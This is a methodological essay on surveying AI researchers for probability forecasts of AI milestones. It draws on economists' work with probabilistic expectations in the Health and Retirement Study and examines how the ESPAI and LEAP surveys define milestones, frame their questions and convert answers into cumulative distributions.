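# Eliciting Probability Distributions over AI Milestones from Researchers: Survey Method, Anchoring and Incentives

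## Asking people for probabilities: from household panels to AI researchers

In surveys, AI researchers forecast when AI will reach a milestone, meaning a stated capability such as doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In many of these surveys, they give probabilities instead of a single year. They may estimate how likely the milestone is within ten years, or give the year by which they think it has a 50% chance of being reached. From a few such answers, an analyst can roughly reconstruct the whole spread of dates that a respondent thinks possible.

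The technique of asking people for probabilities comes largely from economics. Since the early 1990s, household surveys have asked people for the percent chance that they will lose their job, live to 75 or leave an inheritance. Economists call these numerical beliefs about the future probabilistic expectations, and they have gathered a good deal of evidence on whether people can answer such questions and whether the answers are informative. People designing a survey about AI can start from that evidence, but they also have to decide how to define the milestone, how to word the question, whether to pay for accuracy and how to combine the replies. Some of these choices can change the resulting dates by decades.

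### The long distrust of stated expectations

For much of the twentieth century, economists refused to ask people what they wanted. They inferred it from people's choices, a method known as revealed preference analysis, and taught their students to trust behaviour over talk. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) looked for a scientific basis for this attitude and found very little.

In the 1940s the Federal Reserve Board began funding annual surveys, run from the University of Michigan, that asked households whether they expected to be making more or less money a year later. In 1955 a committee of the Board doubted that the answers could predict what any individual would do. George Katona, who led the Michigan work, replied that they could still predict consumer behavior in the aggregate. A contentious conference followed in 1960, then a long study by the economist Juster that found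 little predictive value, and by the mid-1960s economists had rejected data on expectations. Dominitz and Manski (1994), in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, accept the criticisms of the survey questions but object that economists condemned all expectations data when the evidence concerned only answers to vague questions.

Some economists objected more generally that nobody pays survey respondents to think hard or be honest. Dominitz and Manski answer that the same is true when a survey asks about last year's income, and economists readily use those answers. This shows that economists were inconsistent, but not that unpaid forecasts are careful, and the lack of payment is a more serious concern when the forecast is about AI.

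Refusing to ask people what they believed was a problem because choices alone seldom reveal beliefs. Manski illustrates this with the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half. They may do so because they prefer fairness, which is how experimenters interpreted it, or because they are selfish and expect the other player to reject smaller offers. Manski worked through six combinations of preferences and beliefs, and an even split was the best offer in four of them, so the offer alone can't show which of those four applies.

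Economists usually avoided the problem by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's expectations were objectively correct given what they knew. Manski thought this often wildly implausible. Even labour economists, who have data and devote careers to the question, disagree about how much a college degree adds to a person's earnings, so a seventeen-year-old is unlikely to know.

### What a number adds

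Researchers could ask people to describe likelihood in words, as sociologists and pollsters had done for decades. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, asks workers whether losing their job in the next year is very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely. But one person's "fairly likely" may be another's "not too likely", and four options distinguish only coarsely between degrees of uncertainty.

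Manski tried both kinds of question on fifty people in Evanston, Illinois, shortly before the 2000 presidential election. Thirty-six said they would "definitely" vote. Most of them put the chance at 99 or 100 percent, but one said 80 and another 85. The ten who said they would "probably" vote gave chances from 40 to 100 percent, and six of them said 100. We can't learn much about American voters from fifty people in one town, but their answers show that people who choose the same word can have very different probabilities in mind.

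A forced choice loses still more information. Suppose a pollster asks voters which of two candidates they are more likely to vote for, and 60 percent name candidate A. Their answers show only that each of them has at least a 50 percent chance of voting for A. A's expected share of the vote could be anywhere from 30 percent, if they are all at exactly 50 and everyone else is at zero, to 80 percent, if they are all at 100 and everyone else is at 50. Likewise, if 60 percent of AI researchers say that a milestone is more likely than not to arrive by 2040, the average probability across all the researchers surveyed could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent.

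Asking for a best guess is ambiguous in a different way. Hurd and McGarry (1995), in *Evaluation of the Subjective Probabilities of Survival in the Health and Retirement Study*, cite earlier work on a survey that asked people when they expected to retire. Respondents seemed to give the most likely age, but when asked about their expected pension benefits, they seemed to give something closer to an average. An analyst who treats both answers as averages will misinterpret the retirement ages.

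Numerical probabilities avoid much of this. Thirty percent is the same quantity whoever states it, so analysts have better grounds for comparing people, and the number expresses the respondent's uncertainty. Analysts can also detect some errors. Nobody's chance of living to 85 can exceed their chance of living to 75, and if a large group of people each give an event in their own lives a 30 percent chance, it should happen to about 30 percent of them. Juster made part of this case in 1966, a quarter of a century before economists followed him. He asked consumers for their chances of buying a car or an appliance and found that these predicted purchases better than yes-or-no intentions did.

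Sceptics then predicted that respondents would refuse to answer, or would say only 0, 50 or 100. In a later review, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, Manski (2017) reported that people answer such questions at least as readily as verbal ones and use the whole scale, though they round. A stronger objection comes from some psychologists, who hold that people reason about uncertainty in words and should answer in words. Experiments do find that most people prefer to express their own beliefs verbally. But a survey only needs respondents to be willing to give numbers, and in one of those studies virtually everyone was willing when the situation called for it.

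However, when a large US youth survey asked teenagers for their chance of dying within the next year, their answers were far too high and sometimes logically inconsistent. Manski concludes that people's answers usually make sense when the event is well defined and matters to their own lives. An AI milestone does not obviously meet either condition.

### The percent-chance question

The best-studied probability questions are in the US Health and Retirement Study (HRS), which has interviewed a panel of older Americans every two years since 1992. The first round covered 12,652 people, mostly those aged about 51 to 61 and their spouses.

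*HRS 2020 -- Section P* (2020), the expectations section of the Health and Retirement Study questionnaire, begins with the interviewer explaining a scale on which 0 means absolutely no chance and 100 means the event is absolutely sure to happen. The interviewer illustrates the scale with the weather, saying that someone who thinks rain is very unlikely tomorrow might answer 10 percent and someone who thinks the chance is very good might answer 80. Respondents don't have to make a forecast themselves. The Survey of Economic Expectations, a telephone survey that Dominitz and Manski designed in the 1990s, used rain as a practice question, asking respondents for the percent chance of rain where they lived. Both surveys introduce the scale with a familiar topic before asking about harder ones.

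The questions proper come next. People under 65 hear this one:

> What is the percent chance that you will live to be 75 or more?

The interviewer then asks the same question about age 85. People aged 65 and over get a single target age that rises with their own, up to 100 for those in their late eighties. If someone answers exactly 50 to one of these questions, the interviewer may ask a follow-up, because some people say fifty-fifty when they mean they have no idea. Anyone who cannot or will not answer the first three percent-chance questions skips the rest. This spares the respondent, but it means the data come from people who can cope with the format.

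The scale has changed once. In 1992 respondents chose a whole number from 0 to 10, and the study switched to a 0–100 scale in the second round. Analysts rescale both to probabilities.

### Stated survival chances against life tables and deaths

Survival makes a good test because people's answers can be compared with a life table. A life table lists death rates at each age, which can be used to compute the chance that, say, a 55-year-old will reach 75. In *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, Hurd and McGarry (2002) compared the average answers of the 1992 respondents born between 1931 and 1941 with the US life table for 1990.

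| Group | Stated chance of reaching 75 | Life table | Stated chance of reaching 85 | Life table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.5% | 67.7% | 42.7% | 34.9% |
| Women | 66.3% | 74.6% | 46.0% | 43.8% |
| Men | 62.2% | 59.4% | 38.8% | 24.2% |

For age 75, the overall average differs from the life table by only about three points, partly because women and men err in opposite directions. Women understate their chances by about eight points, while men overstate theirs by about three. Respondents know that women live longer than men but underestimate the gap. The errors are larger for age 85, where men overstate their chances by almost fifteen points. Together, the two answers imply that about 66 percent of those who reach 75 will also reach 85 (42.7 divided by 64.5), compared with about 52 percent in the life table.

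Some of the gap may not be error. Death rates had been falling for years, and respondents may have expected further declines, which a life table built from 1990 deaths leaves out. In their earlier article, Hurd and McGarry compared the answers of 55-year-olds with a projected life table for 2000. This raised the table's chance of reaching 85 from 35 to 40 percent, closer to the 43 percent that respondents gave. The HRS also left people living in institutions out of its original sample, and it does not ask these questions when a relative answers for someone, so its respondents should live somewhat longer than the average American.

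The answers also differ between people as actual death rates would suggest. Smokers give themselves lower chances of survival than non-smokers, and richer and better educated people give themselves higher ones. About 98 percent of respondents answered. The data look worst on logical consistency. Only about 70 percent gave a strictly lower chance of living to 85 than to 75, and among people who called living to 75 certain, 42 percent said the same of 85. The coarse scale used in 1992 explains some of this, because a person who thought the chance was 95 percent had to choose between 9 and 10. Hurd and McGarry suspect that misunderstanding explains much of the rest.

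Agreement on average is a weak test, however, because people could reproduce a life table by repeating what they have heard about people in general, without knowing anything about themselves. The panel allows a stronger test because the interviewers went back two years later and found out who had died.

Of the 11,090 people in the Hurd and McGarry sample, 183 had died, 10,642 were alive and the rest could not be traced. Those who died had given themselves, on average, a 45 percent chance of reaching 75, compared with 65 percent among the survivors. For reaching 85, the averages were 28 and 43 percent.

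Because sick people know that they are sick, Hurd and McGarry tested whether a stated chance of survival adds anything to what a survey can learn by other means. They modeled death within two years, controlling for age, sex, income, wealth, schooling, smoking and a list of diagnosed diseases. With these held fixed, a stated chance of 100 percent rather than 0 was associated with a risk of dying that was 1.6 percentage points lower, a difference about as large as the average risk in the sample. When they added people's ratings of their own health, the difference shrank to 0.9 points. People whose mother or father had died between interviews lowered their stated chance of survival, but their ratings of their own health showed no such effect. The stated probability seems to contain information about the future that a report on present health leaves out.

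These results contradict the old suspicion that stated expectations are noise, but they have limits. The full model explains little of who died (its pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit from 0 to 1, was only 0.025), so the answers sort groups of people far better than they forecast any one person's death. The deaths also cover only two years. They show that people who gave themselves a 65 percent chance of reaching 75 were less likely to die than people who said 45 percent, but not whether 65 percent was the right number.

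### From one probability to a distribution

Most HRS questions measure the chance of one event, or of passing one threshold. Younger respondents' answers to the survival questions provide two points on a distribution, and the bequest questions provide up to three (at $10,000, $100,000 and $500,000). These answers are enough to compare people, but they don't record most of what a person believes about, say, their age at death.

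Other surveys ask each respondent for several probabilities about the same quantity. In the Survey of Economic Expectations, the interviewer first asked for the lowest and highest household income the respondent thought possible in the coming year. The answers determined four income thresholds, and the respondent gave the percent chance that income would fall below each one. Surveys of professional forecasters ask economists to divide 100 percent among ranges of possible inflation or growth. AI surveys are closer to these designs than to the typical HRS question because they concern the date of a milestone, which could fall almost anywhere.

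Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and an 80 percent chance by 2060. Let *T* be the year of arrival and *F*(*t*) the probability that *T* is no later than year *t*. Then *F*(2030) = 0.10, *F*(2040) = 0.50 and *F*(2060) = 0.80. These answers are three points on the curve *F*, the researcher's cumulative distribution, which never falls as the years pass. Subtracting one point from a later one gives the chance of arrival between those years, so the chance of arrival between 2040 and 2060 is 0.80 − 0.50, or 30 percent.

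One can also read the curve from a probability to a year. The year at which it reaches a given probability is a quantile, so this researcher's 10% quantile is 2030 and the 80% quantile is 2060. The 50% quantile, here 2040, is the median, so the researcher thinks arrival by that year is as likely as not. A second researcher might have the same median but 10% and 80% quantiles of 2038 and 2043. If both were asked for only one date, they could both say 2040, and nobody would learn that the first is far less sure than the second.

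In the example, 20 percent of the probability remains after 2060, and some of it may be the chance that the milestone never arrives. The cumulative distribution for age at death ends at 100 percent because everyone dies, but the distribution for an AI milestone need not. If the researcher thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the milestone never arrives, the curve levels off at 85 percent and never reaches 90 percent.

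### Who answers the AI surveys

Polls of AI researchers are older than the HRS. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues how many years it would take to reach machine intelligence at the level of an adult human. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran the direct forerunner of today's surveys in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked four groups of specialists for the years by which "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The sample was small and lopsided. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, with response rates ranging from 65 percent among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised to 10 percent in a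 Greek professional association.

The research group AI Impacts ran a larger survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. That is about four times as many respondents as in 2022, when AI Impacts drew on NeurIPS and ICML alone. Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone they were asked about. Each saw four of 39 specific tasks, so each task drew about 250 forecasts. A broader question, about when machines would outperform humans at every task, drew answers from 1,714 people. Averaged over respondents, these forecasts gave a 10 percent chance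 by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the sample's obvious weakness, which is that these people are experts in AI research and not in forecasting.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly, as the HRS does. Its few hundred specialists, including computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy researchers, receive new questions about once a month. The institute also surveys forecasters with strong records and members of the general public for comparison. Because the panel is fixed, researchers can see whether individuals have changed their minds, whereas a shift in the average forecast between two ESPAI surveys could come partly from a change in who replied.

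### What changes when the event is an AI milestone

The survival results carry over to AI only in part. HRS respondents forecasting their own survival know things that no life table contains, such as how they feel and how their parents died. Hurd (2009), in *Subjective Probabilities in Household Surveys*, concludes that stated probabilities predict well when people have a lot of this kind of private information. He contrasts this with the stock market, where the outcome is the same for everyone and nobody has inside knowledge, yet the answers vary enormously.

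An AI milestone has more in common with the stock market. *Measuring and Interpreting Expectations of Equity Returns* (Dominitz and Manski, 2005) analysed a survey question on the chance that $1,000 in a diversified share fund would be worth more in a year's time. In the Michigan Survey of Consumers between 2002 and 2004, the average answer was 46 percent, with a standard deviation of 29 points. People with a college degree disagreed among themselves as much as people without one. Yet the answers were not random, since about 43 percent of the 3,885 people who were asked twice, six months apart, came within ten points of their first answer. So people seem to form their views in fairly steady ways that differ a great deal from person to person. The average answer also followed recent events. It was 66 to 71 percent around the end of the long boom, in 1999 to 2001, and 39 to 54 percent in the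 weaker years that followed.

Some AI researchers do have private knowledge, such as unpublished results, so the comparison is not exact. But it still affects how to interpret disagreement. If one HRS respondent says 30 percent and another says 80, both may be right, because each is answering about their own life. When two AI researchers give those answers for the same milestone, they are forecasting a single event, so the gap must come from what they know, how they reason or how they read the question.

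Forecasts of AI milestones are also harder to check. Hurd and McGarry could compare survival forecasts with what happened to thousands of people, but a milestone arrives at most once, and one outcome cannot show whether 30 percent was a good forecast. A survey with dozens of milestones provides more outcomes to check, though one surprise in the pace of AI research could bring many of them forward together. Many respondents expect the largest milestones to be decades away, and some doubt they will ever arrive. In the Müller and Bostrom survey, 16.5 percent of respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90 percent.

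Finally, a questionnaire has to define an AI milestone, whereas it can ask about death without defining it. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and had to be persuaded to answer. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

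## Defining the milestone and how it will be judged

A survey question about when AI will be able to do people's jobs has to define what would count. A laboratory may show that a machine can do a task years before any employer uses one. The machine may do the task well at ten times a person's wage, or cheaply but with one failure in five. If the question doesn't specify adoption, cost and reliability, respondents will make their own assumptions, and differences in interpretation will look like differences in forecast.

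### Feasible, affordable, reliable

ESPAI and LEAP both put their broadest capability questions in terms of what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption also depends on regulation, social norms and the time organisations take to integrate new tools, which AI researchers do not study professionally. "Could do" still needs a definition. For ESPAI's 39 specific tasks, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. A task can therefore count as feasible before anyone has built a system that does it. In a LEAP question about general progress by 2030, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, were stricter and counted a capability only if a system that has it exists. The system must typically be as reliable as the people who did the work professionally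 in 2025, and its computing cost must not exceed what such a professional would earn in the same time.

The cost limit varies between questions. ESPAI's two broadest milestones require machines to be cheaper than human workers, while a LEAP question from 2026 allows them to cost up to five times as much. A system that did excellent legal work at three times a lawyer's pay would meet LEAP's cost limit but not ESPAI's.

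*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three events that people run together when they discuss human-level AI: a capable system exists, organisations deploy it, and society changes as a result. They conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about dates, because people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

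### Tasks or occupations

In ESPAI's broad question about every task, the milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another question, which received 774 answers in 2023, concerned "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and respondents are told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both. Forecasts for the two milestones have been at least 69 years apart in every round of the survey, although the milestones sound almost the same.

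| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap appears three times, so it is unlikely to be chance. It also should not come from differences between respondents, because the survey assigns questions to them at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Both milestones used the same two answer formats, so whether a question named years or probabilities does not explain the gap either.

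It is also odd that respondents put full automation of labor decades later than high-level machine intelligence. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and its cumulative distribution should be at least as high in every year.

The questions differed in more than the key word:

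- Only the questions on high-level machine intelligence came with an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".
- Before forecasting full automation of labor, respondents gave forecasts for four single occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.
- They also had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and say when that would happen.

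The instruction about disruption probably explains only a little of the gap. Suppose a respondent sees a 20 percent chance of a disruption so severe that the milestone never arrives. A 50 percent chance by 2047 without disruption is then a 40 percent chance overall (0.8 × 50). The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the undisrupted forecast reaches 62.5 percent. The forecast for every task takes only twenty years to climb from 10 to 50 percent, so even if it flattens afterwards, the rise from 50 to 62.5 percent would probably take another decade or two.

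Having to name one of the last jobs that will be automated seems more likely to matter. Someone who has just predicted that, say, psychotherapy will be automated in 2100 can hardly expect all occupations to be automated before then. The respondents who forecast high-level machine intelligence did not have to identify the hardest task, although "every task" includes it. If this is the explanation, the occupation forecasts are the more considered ones, and respondents would have given a later date than 2047 after thinking about hard cases.

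Respondents may also have had different events in mind. Doing a job takes more than doing its tasks one by one, since someone has to decide what to do next, remember what happened last month and take responsibility for the result. A researcher who thinks of tasks as short, separate pieces of work can, without contradiction, expect machines to master all of them long before they can replace a surgeon. The word "occupation" may also lead people to consider adoption, despite the survey's instruction to ignore it. Sarma and colleagues misread the survey this way, describing full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment. Language models drafted most of their text, but human fact-checkers missed the error.

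Measuring the disagreement in years also makes it look larger than it is. The forecast for the every-occupation milestone rises from 10 percent in 2037 to 50 percent in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a ten-point difference in probability moves the date by twenty years. The 10 percent dates for the two milestones are only ten years apart.

Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what causes the gap. Taken literally, the definitions suggest that at least part of it is a framing effect, because "every task" should include the planning and coordination that a job requires. A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, even merges the two sets of answers into one curve. But the survey cannot show how much of the gap comes from framing, because the key word, the instruction and the earlier questions all changed together.

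### An experiment to find the cause

A future survey could vary these features separately. Half the respondents would forecast "every task" and half "every occupation". Within each half, a random half would see the instruction about disruption, a random half would first forecast the four single occupations, and a random half would name a job that will be automated late. If the two questions again drew 2,488 answers, as they did in 2023, each of the sixteen versions would get about 155, but the comparison for each feature would use the whole sample, with about 1,244 people on each side.

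If the dates converged among people who had named a late job, the earlier questions would be the main cause of the difference. If "occupation" still produced later dates with everything else equal, the word itself would matter, which could be because it changes what people think of or because it means something different to them. To tell these two explanations apart, the survey could end by asking for the percent chance that machines can also do every occupation, supposing that they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

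The answer sets a minimum for the occupation forecast. A respondent who gives every task a 50 percent chance of being automatable by 2047, and a 90 percent chance that every occupation would then be automatable too, should give at least 45 percent (0.5 × 0.9) for every occupation by 2047. If the same respondent gives only 20 percent when asked directly, the answers are inconsistent and the gap is a framing effect. If the respondent instead answers 30 percent to the further question, the minimum drops to 15 percent and the direct answer of 20 percent is consistent with it. Such a respondent regards the two milestones as different events. AI Impacts already tests its questions on people who talk aloud as they answer, and could start by trying the further question in those sessions with little extra effort.

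### Resolution criteria

ESPAI's definitions don't specify who judges whether a milestone has been reached, so nobody would have the authority to settle a claim that high-level machine intelligence had arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to score LEAP's forecasts, so most LEAP questions have resolution criteria, which are written rules for determining whether and when a forecast event has happened.

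The institute relies on published data where it can, but even a simple number needs rules for what could go wrong. One LEAP question concerns the best score by any AI model on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI developed the benchmark and reports the scores. Under the question's criteria, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If Epoch AI stops reporting scores once models solve nearly all the problems, the institute will consult at least three outside experts. If a model turns out to have seen the problems in training, the institute may adjust or disqualify its result.

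Another question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The institute has to report the solution for it to count. If people solved the problem with AI's help, five specialists vote on whether the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The answer is no if there is no credible report by the deadline, so a correct proof published a few weeks before the deadline might not count.

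Published data can also change after people have made their forecasts. LEAP respondents forecast the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, and the questionnaire gave the current figure as 2 percent. A later version of the study behind that figure implied about 4.1 percent for late 2024. A respondent who expected the share to double by 2027 would therefore have forecast 4 percent, roughly the revised figure for late 2024.

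Some questions may have no suitable data when they are due to be resolved, in which case the institute will ask the panel for its best estimate. It decided that one question, on how AI will rank among history's technologies by 2040, was too subjective to resolve at all.

### LEAP's three scenarios

General progress in AI is especially hard to judge. In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, respondents read three long scenarios for the end of 2030:

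- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and in some homes a robot can unload the dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days and draft novels that a publisher would take with normal editing.
- **Rapid:** AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every freelance programmer and can cut years of research to months or days.

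No statistic measures which of these scenarios has come true, so the institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which one best matches progress to date. In 2025, respondents forecast the percentage of panelists who would choose each scenario. The average answers were 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

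Two objections followed on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey had no option below "slow". She thought the slow scenario already described something close to human-level AI, and later pointed out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Someone who expected AI to stall could only put their forecast under "slow", and such a demanding lowest option might raise everyone's answers.

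Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied that "best matching" covers any world that falls short of the slow scenario. More scenarios would also have meant more reading, which makes answers worse. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that respondents would have given "slow" more than 28 percent if they had thought it was a high bar. Bouchard answered, correctly, that nobody can detect a bias from one version of a question. Only a second version with a lower floor could show whether the floor mattered. The three options do cover every case, as Murphy said, but the 28 percent combines the slow scenario with everything below it. A one-line fourth option, "less progress than any of these", would have separated them.

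The other objection is that a forecast of how panelists will vote is not a probability of the event. Bouchard compared it to an election, where a candidate whom forecasters expect to get 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning. A forum writer who goes by the name of titotal worked through the consequences; titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that even a perfectly rational respondent would give different numbers for the two. Let *p* be the respondent's probability that progress is rapid, *a* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share who would choose it anyway if it is not. The share the respondent should expect is

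*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

With *p* at 23 percent, *a* at 90 and *b* at 20, this comes to about 36 percent. With the same *a* and *b*, an answer of 23 percent implies that the respondent gives rapid progress a probability of only about 4 percent. The two figures match for every value of *p* only if the respondent expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

Few respondents probably did this calculation, and many may have answered a different question. The text was more than three pages long, with the request at the top and no reminder at the end. One of the panel's forecasters admitted to misreading it. A footnote in the report added to the confusion by describing the answers as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

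Ezra Karger, also an author of the report, defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. The institute therefore could not score a direct forecast of progress, but it can score a forecast of the panel's vote. Karger also saw value in separating a person's own view from the panel's, since a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict what the others will say. titotal replied that one number cannot separate a forecast of progress from a forecast of the panel's judgment. A respondent may answer 50 percent because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and expect the panel to recognise it, or because they expect the panelists to choose at random. Karger added that the report's five main findings did not depend on this question, and titotal accepted that.

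By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario, and it made the same correction in its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording is accurate, but nobody can infer from these answers how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. titotal suggested asking for that probability directly, even though nobody can score it, and asking separately what the panel will say.

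### A question that respondents read in opposite ways

In LEAP's third wave, respondents forecast the percentage of weekly instructional hours that US school students would spend, on average, using AI-powered tutoring or teaching tools. The institute had vetted the question, but respondents interpreted it in opposing ways, and Murphy and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

The background information may have contributed. It cited one survey in which 75 percent of students had used AI at some point, and another in which 49 percent used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least weekly. These are shares of students, but the question was about a share of hours, for which no official figure existed. A student who asks a chatbot one question a week counts towards the 49 percent but adds almost nothing to the hours. The question's wording also leaves it unclear whether a whole class is "using" a tool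 when the teacher runs it at the front of the room.

### A majority vote on AGI

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. Under the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system must be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Respondents gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists, and then the year they would expect this if it happens.

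This avoids the trouble with the scenario question. A majority either agrees or does not, so the answer is the probability of an event. However, the event is a vote, and it will come later than AGI itself if panelists are slow to agree. A system that a company keeps for its own use would not count.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI had been achieved. Assuming this happens, the median chances were 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove that assumption gives about 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. This is rough, since the medians come from separate questions.

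This AGI is in several respects easier to reach than ESPAI's high-level machine intelligence, since it requires no physical work, allows some failures and may cost more than people do, but its forecast date is no earlier. The two surveys asked different people in different years, so the comparison proves little, though it does show that a less demanding definition does not guarantee an earlier forecast. A footnote to the institute's article defines AGI differently again, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and does not mention cost.

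### Checks for a draft definition

- Write the sentence that will report the result before sending out the survey, and make sure the question asks for exactly that. This would have caught the error in the LEAP scenario question.
- Invent some awkward cases, such as an unreleased model, a demonstration that costs a fortune or a system that fails one time in ten. Have two colleagues decide separately whether each one counts, and rewrite the definition wherever they disagree.
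- Name the judge, the deadline and a fallback in case the data source changes or disappears.
- Give people who expect less than the lowest option, or who expect the milestone never to arrive, a way to say so.
- State what respondents should assume about wars, regulation and other disruptions, and use the same words for every milestone that readers will compare.
- Ask a few people from the target group to explain the question in their own words before they answer it.
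- If two wordings seem equivalent, give each to a random half of the sample.

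## Ways to ask for a whole distribution

Once the milestone is defined, the survey has to collect enough numbers from each respondent to sketch a cumulative distribution. Several formats can do this, but they capture different parts of the curve, and respondents make different mistakes with each.

A hypothetical example makes these ways of asking easier to compare. At the end of 2026, a researcher gives high-level machine intelligence (ESPAI's "every task" milestone) a 10 percent chance of existing by the end of 2030, 25 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2046 and 75 percent by 2066. She gives a 15 percent chance that it will never exist.

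### Fixed years

In the fixed-years format, the survey names the years and the respondent supplies the probabilities:

> How likely is it that high-level machine intelligence will exist in 10 years? In 20 years? In 40 years?

A researcher who is asked how likely a milestone is within 10, 20 and 40 years might answer 25, 50 and 75 percent. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) uses these intervals, although its questions about occupations use 10, 20 and 50 years. According to Grace and colleagues, the 40 got into an earlier round by mistake, and they kept it so the rounds would stay comparable.

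The answers give the height of the curve at three dates, which is ideal for a reader who wants the chance by one of those dates. They don't show how the curve rises between dates. The researcher's 25 percent for the first ten years could all fall in 2027 or all in 2036.

The choice of years matters most when the milestone is close. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecasts gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, the earliest date on the fixed-years form. Someone who expected a task to become feasible in two years and someone who expected it in eight could both have answered 90 percent for that date. If the form had also asked about two and five years, their answers would have differed.

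The most common visible error is giving probabilities that fall over time. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 respondents did this in at least one set of answers. Seven of them also gave answers that added up to 100 percent, apparently because they thought they had to divide 100 percent among the periods. Grace and colleagues removed both kinds of answer.

Software can immediately reject probabilities that fall over time, but it can't always detect the other misreading, in which respondents give a separate probability for each period. Answers of 10, 30 and 60 percent rise as they should and also add up to 100. They may be cumulative probabilities, or they may be probabilities for separate periods, in which case the cumulative probabilities are 10, 40 and 100 percent. The form could restate the answer in words: "You see a 60 percent chance by 2066, and a 40 percent chance that it comes later or never."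 A respondent who meant separate periods would probably notice the mistake.

### Fixed probabilities

The fixed-probabilities format reverses the task:

> In how many years do you expect a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence exists? A 50 percent chance? A 90 percent chance?

The researcher answers 4 years, 20 years and never. ESPAI's forms for tasks and occupations also describe the three levels in words, as a small chance, an even chance and a high chance.

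These answers give the dates at which the cumulative probability reaches three levels. Respondents supply the dates themselves, so a person who expects the milestone in three years and a person who expects it in a century can both give informative answers on the same form. This is useful in a survey that covers both near and distant milestones.

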